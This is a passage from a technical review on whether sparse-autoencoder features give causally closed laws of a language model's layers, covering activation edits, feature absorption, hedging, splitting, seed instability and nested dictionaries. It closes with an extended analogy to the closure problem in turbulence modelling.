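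The predictions became much worse over further layers. Their direction worsened gradually, but their size could become very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local model keeps the normalisation factors from the unedited run. Single-layer transcoders did not solve the problem. They predicted direction about as accurately and had a lower error after one layer, but in the largest versions the errors then grew slightly faster.

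The local model also keeps its reconstruction errors fixed. In the network, however, an edit can change all the later errors, which then affect later latents. Unless the latents determine the errors, no law written only in terms of latents can predict this part of the network's response.

Ameisen and colleagues often had to exaggerate their edits to change the output. In a prompt that the model completes with the acronym "DAG", multiplying the latent for "say something with A as its second letter" by −1 had only a minor effect, while multiplying it by −5 had a visible one. They suspect that their edits capture each mechanism incompletely. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about how the model handles ordinary text, because the edits with the clearest effects often move latents furthest from the values that text produces.

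### Reproducing a change of input with a few latents

Another kind of test tries to reproduce a change that a different input would cause. Shi and colleagues describe one that Makelov and colleagues (2025) applied to GPT-2 small, using sentences such as one in which Kristi gives a mango to Juana. The experimenter copies an activation from a run on an altered sentence, records how the model's answer changes, and then tests whether changing at most k latents has the same effect. The number of edits is limited because, with enough of them, even a dictionary of random directions could rebuild almost any activation.

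Trained dictionaries did much better on this test than dictionaries whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, so the trained directions helped control the model. But the experimenter knows the desired effect in advance and looks for latents that produce it, whereas a law has to predict the effect from the latents.

Other editing tests can fail to distinguish trained directions from nearly random ones. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary dictionaries with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed random, or whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. On RAVEL, which tests edits to particular facts about an entity, these versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary dictionaries scored 0.72. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features, unless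 a random dictionary fails at the same edit.

A latent can also have the right direction and still be useless for edits. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Bal trained dictionaries in a toy setting with known features. For 22 features, the dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.90 to the true one. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of these 22 features had a matching latent that never activated when the feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, up to 17 did.

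If a latent is inactive when its feature is present, setting it to zero changes nothing, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect. The feature's contribution to the activation must lie in other latents or in the reconstruction error. Comparing directions alone does not reveal this failure, because a law that predicts the effect of changing a feature depends on the latent's value as well as its direction.

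### Exchanging one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provide the strongest evidence that a small part of an activation can predict some effects of an edit. For each token in Claude Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, they calculated a direction along which a small change in the activation makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts so that the direction would reflect a general disposition to produce the token.

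They then obtained a vector for each of many concepts by recording the activation after "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into the best combination of 16 token directions, which held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder.

In the main experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers swapped the chosen item's component, say soccer's, with that of an item outside the model's ten most likely answers, say rugby's. The new item reached the top five answers on 88 percent of trials when they swapped the token directions themselves, 59 percent when they swapped only the small components, and 5 percent when they swapped only the remainders.

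Even the remainder's slight effect depended on the token directions. When the researchers kept the activations along the relevant token directions at their original values in every layer, swapping the remainders had no effect.

Someone who knows that the small component has changed from soccer to rugby can therefore often predict the model's new answer while ignoring more than nine-tenths of the concept vector's variance. However, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. The small component is naturally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling made it about four times as strong relative to the remainder. The comparison shows that the small component's direction matters much more per unit of length, but not how much each component contributes to the effect at its natural size.

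Gurnee and colleagues found that the token directions control intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out. This is more informative than the directions' control over the model's output, which is not very surprising because the researchers chose them for their effect on its words. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the model first has to identify a spider. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 prompts of this type, swapping small components, which here held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance, produced the predicted answer on 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainders produced it on 28 percent of trials, or 6 percent when the researchers held the small component fixed.

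The same edit should also work wherever the model uses the concept. For example, exchanging "France" for "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76, and doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. Even with the stronger edit, a law based on these directions alone would have predicted the wrong answer in nearly half the trials.

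Some behaviour did not depend on the exchanged directions. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and exchanged the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while it read the question. The model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Similarly, editing the model's representation of the number of characters in a line changed the number it reported from 46 to 65 but not where it broke its lines.

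The network must therefore hold information about language and line length outside the directions that the researchers exchanged. A description that omits this information could predict the model's answers to direct questions but not its entire next layer, so these experiments do not establish closure. They mainly measure the model's output after an edit but do not show whether the small component predicts its own later values. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has shown whether a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction captures this component.

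### Flat regions and sharp responses

The size of an edit can matter as much as its direction. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually changed one prompt's activation after the first layer into another's. The output hardly changed within the first region, then changed sharply at its boundary. Networks with random weights had no such regions. The boundaries became sharper with training and were sharper in larger models. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of gates switched sign along the way.

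Within such a region, many different activations have nearly the same effect, which should make closure easier. But a law that predicts an effect proportional to the edit will overestimate the effect of small edits and underestimate the jump at the boundary. Flat regions might also help explain why Ameisen and colleagues had to exaggerate their edits, although their experiments did not test this.

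Flat regions are what one would expect from error correction, in which a network removes interference before it accumulates. However, correction should suppress interference without suppressing real features, so the network should respond more readily to changes along feature directions than to mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated activations at an early layer towards one direction, another direction, or a mixture of the two, and measured how far they had to go before the activation near the end of the network changed by a set amount. They then fitted the rule

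(x/x₀)^p + (y/y₀)^p = 1

where x and y are the parts of the change along the two directions, and x₀ and y₀ are the amounts needed along each direction alone. If the network is equally sensitive to both directions and p is 2, an equal mixture needs the same total change as either direction. If p is 2.3, the mixture needs about 5 percent more. In the extreme case, where each direction has its own independent threshold, it needs 41 percent more.

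The value of p matters because a response with p = 2 cannot favour more directions than the space has dimensions, and features in superposition outnumber the dimensions. In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions that separate pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". It was 2.19 for the most active latents of a sparse autoencoder and about 2 for random directions. A stricter control, which used averages of differences between unrelated activations, also gave about 2. The result for sentence pairs held in five other language models.

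The measured preference for these directions is small, but the true preference may be larger because the features were estimated imperfectly. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. A high p is not enough to identify a feature, however. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest p, their preliminary results included some that did not otherwise behave like features.

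They also discuss explanations of flat regions that do not involve correcting individual features. Training may make networks robust in general, so that all activations in a broad region lead to similar results. Or natural activations may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may return slightly displaced activations to it. General robustness does not by itself explain why p exceeds 2 for likely features but not for the controls. A return to the surface could fit the results without requiring each feature to have one fixed direction throughout the space.

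If later layers return displaced activations to natural ones, a causally closed description could also predict the effects of small unnatural edits, because the network would soon be back in a state the criterion covers. But the network does not appear to remove the errors of current dictionaries in this way, since the loss rises roughly in proportion to the size of the error.

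## Feature splitting and absorption

A latent can stay at zero while its feature is present, because another latent may represent that feature on some inputs. This can happen even when the dictionary reproduces the activation perfectly. The difficulty is then the choice of variables, which affects both whether a law exists and how long it is.

Splitting is the mildest form of the problem. Several narrower latents in a large dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64 text in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Splits like these do little harm, since anyone who wants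 the broad property can add the narrow latents together.

### A latent for S that is silent on "short"

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. A latent appears to track a general property but fails to activate on some inputs that have it. On those inputs, a more specific latent represents both the general property and its own. Chanin and colleagues found absorption by studying how Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, names the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's activations) and looked for the latent that best matched it.

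In one dictionary, the latent for words starting with S was a fairly good classifier, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of S words that the latent activates on with the share of its activations that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But it did not activate on "short", although the model can identify that word's first letter. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had an overlap of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

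Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the letter S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6. According to Shi and colleagues, no other latent had an effect above 0.5. After the experimenters removed the S direction from the latent's decoder vector, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. These results are strong evidence that this latent supplied the letter, but they cover only one word in one dictionary.

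Chanin and colleagues then searched hundreds of dictionaries and found absorption in all of them. The average rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, reaching about 35 percent in the worst cases. They consider their measure conservative, because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. But it depends on thresholds they set by hand, and they did not estimate how often it produces false positives. Later work such as *Tree SAE* (2026), which trains dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy, uses the same first-letter test, so much of the evidence about absorption concerns spelling.

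### Absorption with two features

A small construction from the same paper shows why training produces absorption. Let feature 1 be "starts with S" and feature 2 be "is the word short", so that feature 2 occurs only with feature 1. Both have value 1 when present, and their directions w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and of length 1. The dictionary has two latents:

z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂) · h)

z₂ = ReLU(w₂ · h)

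ĥ = z₁w₁ + z₂(w₂ + δw₁)

The number δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone with probability 0.2 and both features occur with probability 0.1.

| Features present | Probability | z₁, z₂ without absorption | z₁, z₂ with full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Feature 1 alone | 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

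The reconstruction is exact in every row for any δ. With full absorption, latent 1 is inactive when both features are present, and latent 2's decoder vector, w₁ + w₂, reconstructs the whole activation. The latents add up to 0.4 on average without absorption and 0.3 with it, so a penalty on their total size favours absorption. Because this calculation compares only dictionaries of one form, it does not prove that the best possible dictionary shows absorption. But Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in dictionaries they trained on artificial activations with such a pair of features.

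The two directions are perpendicular and fit in two dimensions, so there is no superposition or interference. A network with a separate dimension for every feature could still yield a dictionary with absorption.

Suppose that a feature in the next layer copies feature 1. A rule that uses latent 1 alone fails when both features are present, which is a third of the cases in which feature 1 is present. A rule that uses z₁ + z₂ is exact. For any degree of absorption δ, f₁ = z₁ + δz₂ and f₂ = z₂, so the latents determine the features. If the features have closure, so does the whole dictionary, even though no single latent follows the simple law that its label suggests. Virtual weights already include the missing term, because a later latent that reads along w₁ has a weight of 1 from latent 1 and δ from latent 2.

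Absorption makes rules about features longer. If 1,000 word latents have each absorbed "starts with S", a rule about the letter S needs 1,001 weights instead of one, and the labels of those latents give a reader little reason to expect the extra weights.

This conclusion also assumes that features are either fully present or absent. With full absorption, latent 1 computes ReLU(f₁ − f₂), so when f₂ is 1, every value of f₁ up to 1 gives the same latents. Training partly compensates for this. In a version of the experiment where the strength of feature 1 varied, latent 1 stayed weakly active alongside the other latent, with a value of 0.22 when f₁ was 1, 0.12 when f₁ was 0.9, and 0 when f₁ was 0.75. When f₁ was below about 0.78, the latents hardly changed with it. The lost information goes into the reconstruction error, and closure fails if the next layer responds to the strength of feature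 1.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different distortion. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features into the latents it has. For example, a dictionary for the same two features, with the same probabilities, might have only one latent, which reads and writes along a single direction of length 1. If that direction is w₁, the reconstruction misses w₂ whenever both features are present, giving an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the direction 22.5 degrees towards w₂ lowers the error to about 0.059. Training therefore produces a latent that is mostly "starts with S" with some "short" mixed in.

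In this example, a stronger sparsity penalty does not help because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs. The reconstruction term of the training objective causes hedging, whereas the sparsity term causes absorption.

Hedging is also worse for closure than absorption is. The tilted latent has a value of 0.92 for feature 1 alone and 1.31 for both features, which distinguishes the two cases. But if strengths can vary, feature 1 alone at a strength of 1.41 also gives 1.31. A single latent value can't determine two independent strengths, and no rule for combining latents can recover a variable that the dictionary doesn't have.

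Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained dictionaries and continuing the training. If the old latents had contained a little of the missing features, their decoder vectors should have moved along the directions of the new latents. At every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, the vectors moved more along those directions than along random ones, and the effect was by far the largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. In one case, an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used in stylesheet links, lost a component to a new latent for those links.

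Shi and colleagues point out that the network itself may merge correlated features, in which case a merged latent describes the network correctly.

### When a finer description predicts worse

A larger dictionary leaves out less, but it does not always come closer to closure. A system with four states shows why. State a always moves to c, b to d, c to a, and d to b. Grouping the states as {a, b} and {c, d} gives a closed description, because each group always follows the other.

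Now separate c from d but leave a and b together. From {a, b} the system moves to c if it was in a and to d if it was in b, and the description does not record which. If the four states are equally likely, the average uncertainty about the next group rises from zero to half a bit. Separating a from b as well restores closure. (The state two steps earlier would also settle the matter, since c leads back to c, but a rule from one layer's features to the next cannot use it.)

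The three-group description still predicts everything that the two-group description did. It fails because it distinguishes c from d without recording what causes the difference. Extra latents at the later layer can raise H(z′ | z) because they add to what must be predicted, while extra latents at the earlier layer cannot, because they only add information to predict from.

Even a harmless split can therefore break closure. For example, one layer's dictionary might have a single latent for words starting with L, while the next layer's has one for capital L and another for lowercase l. If no other latent at the first layer records capitalisation, the first layer's latents can be used to predict the sum of the two later latents, but not which one will be active. Widening only the later dictionary would then increase the closure error while improving the reconstruction at that layer.

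### Splits that no feature explains

Even a very wide dictionary might not include the causes as well as the effects, because splits may not always follow real distinctions in the network. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small's activations for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. One attribute the model uses is whether the right name came first or second. Although this attribute has only two values, the dictionaries spread it over ten or more latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no evident common meaning.

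Overfitting to one training run doesn't fully explain this, because dictionaries trained with other random seeds or other data learned similar latents more often than expected by chance. Makelov and colleagues then drew artificial activations from two round clouds of points, so only two features existed. A dictionary with many random latents achieved a lower training loss than the ideal two-latent dictionary. They state that such dictionaries exist for any weight on the sparsity penalty. Shi and colleagues report the advantage for weights up to about 7, with 1,000 latents in 100 dimensions. Presumably the extra latents reduce the loss by fitting the scatter within each cloud.

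So the training objective can favour a split that corresponds to nothing in the process that generated the data. Makelov and colleagues do not call every such split a failure, because a property that looks simple to people may not belong to the best sparse description of the network. Nobody appears to have tested whether the ten latents play different roles in the model. If they do not, a law that has to predict which one will be active is predicting an arbitrary split in the dictionary.

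### Whether any set of latents is canonical

These results raise the question of whether there is a correct set of latents to find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They tested completeness by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. For GPT-2 small, 657 of the latents in a 1,536-latent dictionary resembled none in a 768-latent dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction, so it had missed some information altogether rather than just describing it more coarsely.

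"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. It rebuilt the vector for "Einstein" from latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. These latents resembled those of ordinary small dictionaries.

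Sparsity can again explain this. A network that represents three colours and three shapes separately has six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent to represent the same square. If each input contains one coloured shape, the active features determine the active latent and vice versa, so closure is unaffected. But a rule about blue things needs one weight if it uses the six features and three if it uses the nine latents.

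It is uncertain how far this goes in real dictionaries. The second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance of the decoder vectors, so the "Einstein" latent may contain something that its components don't capture. Leask and colleagues also decomposed the decoder weights without testing whether the network uses the components separately. They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary's size to suit the task. If so, a law stated in terms of features would depend on the size chosen.

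### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The dictionaries shared just 30 percent of their latents. Leask and colleagues had matched 94 percent between two dictionaries with 3,072 latents, so the result depends heavily on the model, the dictionary and the matching rule.

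Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a decoder overlap of at least 0.7. About 52 percent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, while 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Training for ten times as long left about 8 percent unstable. A dictionary trained with the older penalty on total size had only 0.3 percent unstable latents, but it explained 83 percent of the variance instead of 89.

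Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Most of the unstable latents respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. A law that used only the stable latents would therefore keep most of what affects the model's predictions, and two researchers who used different seeds would largely agree on it.

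Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable latents are different coordinates for the same information. In an artificial dataset, they placed 20 features in a common plane and 80 others in general directions. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the runs tended to recover the same plane. A theorem in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes the same kind of ambiguity in linear autoencoders, where all the best solutions share a subspace but can use different directions within it.

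The evidence is weaker in GPT-2, because the unstable latents spread over an effective 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, and agreement on so large a subspace rules out little. Where the explanation holds, instability makes the individual weights of the law partly arbitrary but doesn't threaten closure, since any set of coordinates for the subspace determines the same activation.

### Curved features covered by many latents

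If some features are curves, we would also expect arbitrary coordinates. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for temperatures, ages, colours and days of the week lie along smooth curved shapes. Moving an activation along such a shape, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly.

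A dictionary can describe a curve with a small, fixed set of latents whose directions span the curve, so that their values act as coordinates, or with many latents that each respond to a short stretch of it. If 12 evenly spaced latents cover a circle of radius 1 and only the nearest one is active, the reconstruction is off by up to 0.26. With 24 latents, it is off by up to 0.13. Adding more latents keeps reducing the error, even though the circle has only two dimensions.

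The choice between coordinates and stretches affects the length of the rule. If the network rotates every point on the circle by a quarter turn, a rule in coordinates needs one rotation matrix of four numbers, while a rule in stretches needs an entry for each of the 12 latents. The stretches at the next layer may also begin and end in different places. Predicting which one will be active then requires the position within the current stretch, which the latents may not record.

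According to Shi and colleagues, when Bhalla and colleagues tested five dictionary designs on Llama-3.1-8B, the explained variance kept rising as they allowed more latents per curve, well past the number of dimensions the curve occupies. For calendar years, most of the dictionaries contained some latents for decades and others for the final digit. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries trained with different random seeds differ partly because a curve can be divided into segments in many equally good ways. They propose looking for groups of latents that tend to activate together or to exclude one another, and treating each group as the unit. If the network does treat each curve as one feature, a law relating groups might be much shorter than a law relating latents.

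### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls. It orders its latents and trains the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. In *Feature Hedging*, the groups contain the first 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The training loss adds up the losses of all the groups:

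loss = Σ_m (‖h − ĥ_m‖² + sparsity penalty on the first m latents)

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. General properties tend to go into the early latents, because those have to work without the later ones.

The example with two features shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains only latent 1. With full absorption, latent 1 does not fire when both features are present, which happens on a tenth of inputs. The first group then misses the entire activation, whose squared length is 2, and this adds 0.2 to the loss. Without absorption, it misses only w₂, which adds 0.1. The tilted latent from the hedging example would add even less, 0.059. Chanin and colleagues found that nested dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging, since each inner group is in effect a narrow dictionary.

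One distortion subtracts the more specific feature from latent 1's encoder and the other adds it, so Chanin and colleagues gave the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group made the distortions nearly cancel. In Gemma-2-2B, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores compared with both ordinary dictionaries and standard nested ones. Chanin and colleagues also show that a single weight cannot always balance the distortions for every feature.

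Comparisons between designs somewhat favour nesting. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, a benchmark covering more than 200 dictionaries, Matryoshka dictionaries led on five of eight measures at the largest width. They were also the only design in which absorption did not worsen as the dictionary grew. In a 2026 audit, Chanin judged two of the eight measures unreliable but did not test the absorption measure. Nesting imposes a hierarchy whether or not the network has one, so a hierarchy of latents is not evidence that the network uses it.

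The training loss trains each group to reconstruct its own layer's activation and has no term for predicting the next layer's latents. As in the four-state system, the first 128 latents could be nearly closed while the first 512 are not, or the reverse. Nested dictionaries make this easy to check. A researcher could train one at each of two successive layers, fit a law from each group in the first layer to the group of equal size in the next, and find the size with the smallest closure error relative to what the group retains.

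## The closure problem in turbulence compared

Engineers who simulate turbulence also have to choose how fine a description to use, and almost any computationally feasible choice leaves a closure error. Turbulence is the irregular, swirling motion of a fluid, as in the air behind a lorry or the water in a fast river. The Navier–Stokes equations describe this motion, but solving them down to the smallest swirls takes too much computation for most practical flows. Engineers therefore calculate an averaged or smoothed version of the flow. This version does not obey the original equations, and the closure problem is to correct for the difference without calculating the omitted details.

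### The average of a product

Suppose the air at some height above the ground moves horizontally at speed u and vertically at speed v, in metres per second. Half the time u is 1 and v is 1, so slow air rises. The other half, u is 3 and v is −1, so fast air sinks. On average, u is 2 and v is 0. The product uv measures how much horizontal momentum the air carries upwards, and its average is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so momentum moves downwards.

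If the fast air rises and the slow air sinks instead, the averages are still 2 and 0, but the average product is +1 and momentum moves upwards. Someone who knew only the average speeds could not tell the two flows apart, and multiplying those averages would give 0, which is the wrong average product for both.

If each speed is split into its average and a fluctuation, so that u = ⟨u⟩ + u′ and v = ⟨v⟩ + v′, then

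⟨uv⟩ = ⟨u⟩⟨v⟩ + ⟨u′v′⟩

The Navier–Stokes equations contain products of velocities because a moving fluid carries its momentum with it. Averaging the equations therefore leaves terms like ⟨u′v′⟩, the average product of two velocity fluctuations. Multiplied by the fluid's density, these terms make up the Reynolds stress. The averages are the resolved variables, and the fluctuations are the unresolved ones.

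The equation for the Reynolds stress contains averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, which are also unknown. A simpler equation, du/dt = −u², has the same difficulty. The average of u falls at the rate ⟨u²⟩, and ⟨u²⟩ falls at the rate 2⟨u³⟩. Suppose u is equally likely to be 1 or 3 in one case, and in another it is 0 with probability 0.2 and 2.5 with probability 0.8. In both cases the average is 2 and the average square is 5, but the average cubes are 14 and 12.5, so the average squares immediately start to diverge. Every further equation adds another unknown, so the modeller eventually has to stop adding equations and estimate the next unknown from the quantities they already include.

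### Large-eddy simulation and eddy viscosity

Large-eddy simulation discards less than full averaging does. It replaces the velocity at each point with a weighted average over a small neighbourhood of width Δ, called the filter width. The computer follows the large swirls, or eddies, as they move, and only the eddies smaller than about Δ are unresolved. With the brackets now standing for the local average, the missing term is the subgrid stress,

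τ_ij = ⟨u_i u_j⟩ − ⟨u_i⟩⟨u_j⟩

where i and j each stand for one of the three directions in space.

Smagorinsky (1963) proposed a way to estimate this stress that is still in wide use, in *General Circulation Experiments With the Primitive Equations*. The model treats small eddies as extra friction. Viscosity is a fluid's internal friction, and the extra part is called the eddy viscosity, ν_t. Apart from a component that acts like a pressure, the model sets

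τ_ij = −2 ν_t S_ij, with ν_t = (C_s Δ)² |S|

Here S_ij is the rate at which the smoothed flow stretches and shears the fluid, |S| is its overall size, and C_s is a constant. Suppose the wind speed changes by 10 metres per second for each metre of height, the filter width is 3 centimetres and C_s is 0.2. The eddy viscosity is then (0.2 × 0.03)² × 10 = 0.00036 square metres per second, about 24 times the viscosity of air.

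The formula needs no information about individual small eddies, and it always removes energy from the large ones, as small eddies do on average. But it is crude. *Improved Turbulence Models Based on Large Eddy Simulation* (Bardina, Ferziger and Reynolds, 1983) notes that a C_s of about 0.2 suits turbulence that is statistically the same in all directions, while simulations of flow in a channel needed 0.065. The formula squares C_s, so the lower value reduces the eddy viscosity by a factor of about nine. The true stress also points in different directions from the formula's stress. *Physics-Constrained Neural Closure for Lattice Boltzmann Large-Eddy Simulation* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the stress a neural network had learned to predict could not be represented by any eddy viscosity.

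### The matching term in a network

Sanderse, Stinis and colleagues (2024) put the missing term in a general form in *Scientific Machine Learning for Closure Models in Multiscale Problems*, a review. If u is the full state, A is the averaging and F is the equations of motion, the missing term is

C = A(F(u)) − F(A(u))

The commutator error, C, is the difference between applying the equations before averaging and applying them afterwards. A closure model estimates C from the averaged state alone.

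For a network with activation h, encoders E and E′, and a feature-level law G, the closure error is

E′(F(h)) − G(E(h))

where F is now the network's own layer. Both expressions run the detailed system and then coarsen the result, and subtract what one gets by coarsening first. The correspondence is an analogy rather than an established result, and it is not exact. A smoothed velocity is still a velocity, so the original equations can be applied to it as a first guess. A list of latents is not an activation, so the original layer cannot take it as input. The nearest equivalent is the trivial law that decodes the latents and runs the original layer on the result. Its closure error comes entirely from the reconstruction error e. If G is a transcoder or a set of virtual weights, the closure error also includes whatever the law itself gets wrong.

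The two errors also have different causes. The usual filters commute with the linear parts of the fluid equations, so only the products of velocities produce a residual stress. In a network, closure can fail even in a linear layer if the next latents depend on something the current ones omit.

The analogy is useful for judging attribution graphs, which include reconstruction errors copied from a run of the original network. The equivalent in fluid dynamics would be a coarse simulation that receives the true subgrid stress at every step from a full simulation. It should follow the large eddies very closely, but it would require running the full simulation first, which a closure model does not.

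### Two kinds of test

Researchers test closure models in two ways. In an a priori test, they calculate the true subgrid stress from a full simulation and compare it with the model's estimate point by point. In an a posteriori test, they put the model into a coarse simulation and check the resulting flow. Clark, Ferziger and Reynolds (1979) carried out an early a priori test in *Evaluation of subgrid-scale models using an accurately simulated turbulent flow*. They concluded that the usual models captured the subgrid stresses only moderately well, and their attempts to find better ones failed.

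Bardina and colleagues then found a model that did much better on this test. They assumed that the largest unresolved eddies resemble the smallest resolved ones, so their scale-similarity model smooths the already smoothed velocity again and uses what this removes to estimate the stress. In turbulence that was the same in all directions, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the true stresses, compared with 0.24 for Smagorinsky's model. In a sheared flow, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.05.

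The scale-similarity model failed when it was used to run a simulation forward in time. Turbulence should die away without stirring, but with this model alone the simulated turbulence did not lose energy. Smagorinsky's model reproduced both the decay measured in a wind-tunnel experiment and the distribution of the remaining energy among eddies of different sizes. The constant in that simulation was 0.21, close to the theoretical value, so tuning alone does not explain the agreement.

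A model's predictions can correlate perfectly with the true energy transfer and still give the wrong average. Suppose the true rates at which energy leaves the large eddies at four points are 5, −3, 5 and −3, an average of 1. A model that predicts 4, −4, 4 and −4 has a perfect correlation with the truth but removes no energy overall. A model that predicts 1 everywhere has no correlation with the truth but removes the right amount. The scale-similarity model was close to the first case. Bardina and colleagues would have had to multiply its stresses by 22 in one flow and 25 in the other to remove energy at the right average rate. Adding an eddy-viscosity model to it gave both a high correlation and the right loss of energy.

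*Approaching the optimal closure* (Agdestein and Sanderse, 2026) gives a less dramatic picture. It compares the relative errors of several models in the stress and in the simulated velocity for one turbulent flow. Its version of Smagorinsky's model recalculates the model's constant as the flow changes. The gradient model estimates the stress from products of velocity gradients.

| Model | Error in the stress | Error in the simulated velocity |
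|---|---|---|
| No closure model | 100% | 43% |
| Smagorinsky, recalculated constant | 96% | 39% |
| Gradient model | 47% | 36% |
| Neural networks | 44–45% | 35% |

Here both tests rank the models in the same order. But Smagorinsky's model improved the simulated velocity more than half as much as the neural networks did, even though its stress predictions were hardly better than predicting zero. The gradient model did well in the table but let energy build up in the smallest resolved eddies, and its simulations broke down in several other settings. *Invariant Data-Driven Subgrid Stress Modeling in the Strain-Rate Eigenframe* (2021) attributes the gradient model's instability to the model removing too little energy.

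A priori tests are still useful. *Synthetic Turbulence, Fractal Interpolation and Large-Eddy Simulation* points out that a forward simulation mixes the closure model's errors with those of the numerical method, so a bad result may not reveal much about the model. It also calls a high correlation in a priori tests very desirable but not sufficient.

### Layers in place of time steps

Measuring how well a dictionary reconstructs one layer is like an a priori test, because the dictionary receives true activations and its output is compared with the true result. Substituting dictionaries at every layer and letting their errors compound is like an a posteriori test. The two tests can disagree as much here as they do in turbulence. The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues missed about 11.5 percent of the variance but preserved the model's top token on only half of the test prompts.

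Networks also offer a parallel to the turbulence model that works despite correlating poorly. The small components of concept vectors that Gurnee and colleagues isolated disproportionately influence the network's answers, so a dictionary that kept them and little else would score badly on reconstruction but might work well in the network. Fluid dynamicists know that their models must, among other things, get the rate of energy loss right. Interpretability researchers can measure a dictionary's effect on the network's output, but they have no comparable quantity to check at each layer.

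The tests give different results partly because a model's inputs change once it runs on its own results. When Agdestein and Sanderse gave their version of Smagorinsky's model the true smoothed flow, its median rate of energy removal was about 1.5 times the true one, but in its own simulation it removed too little energy at every eddy size. Similarly, in a fully substituted network, earlier dictionaries distort the activations that later ones receive.

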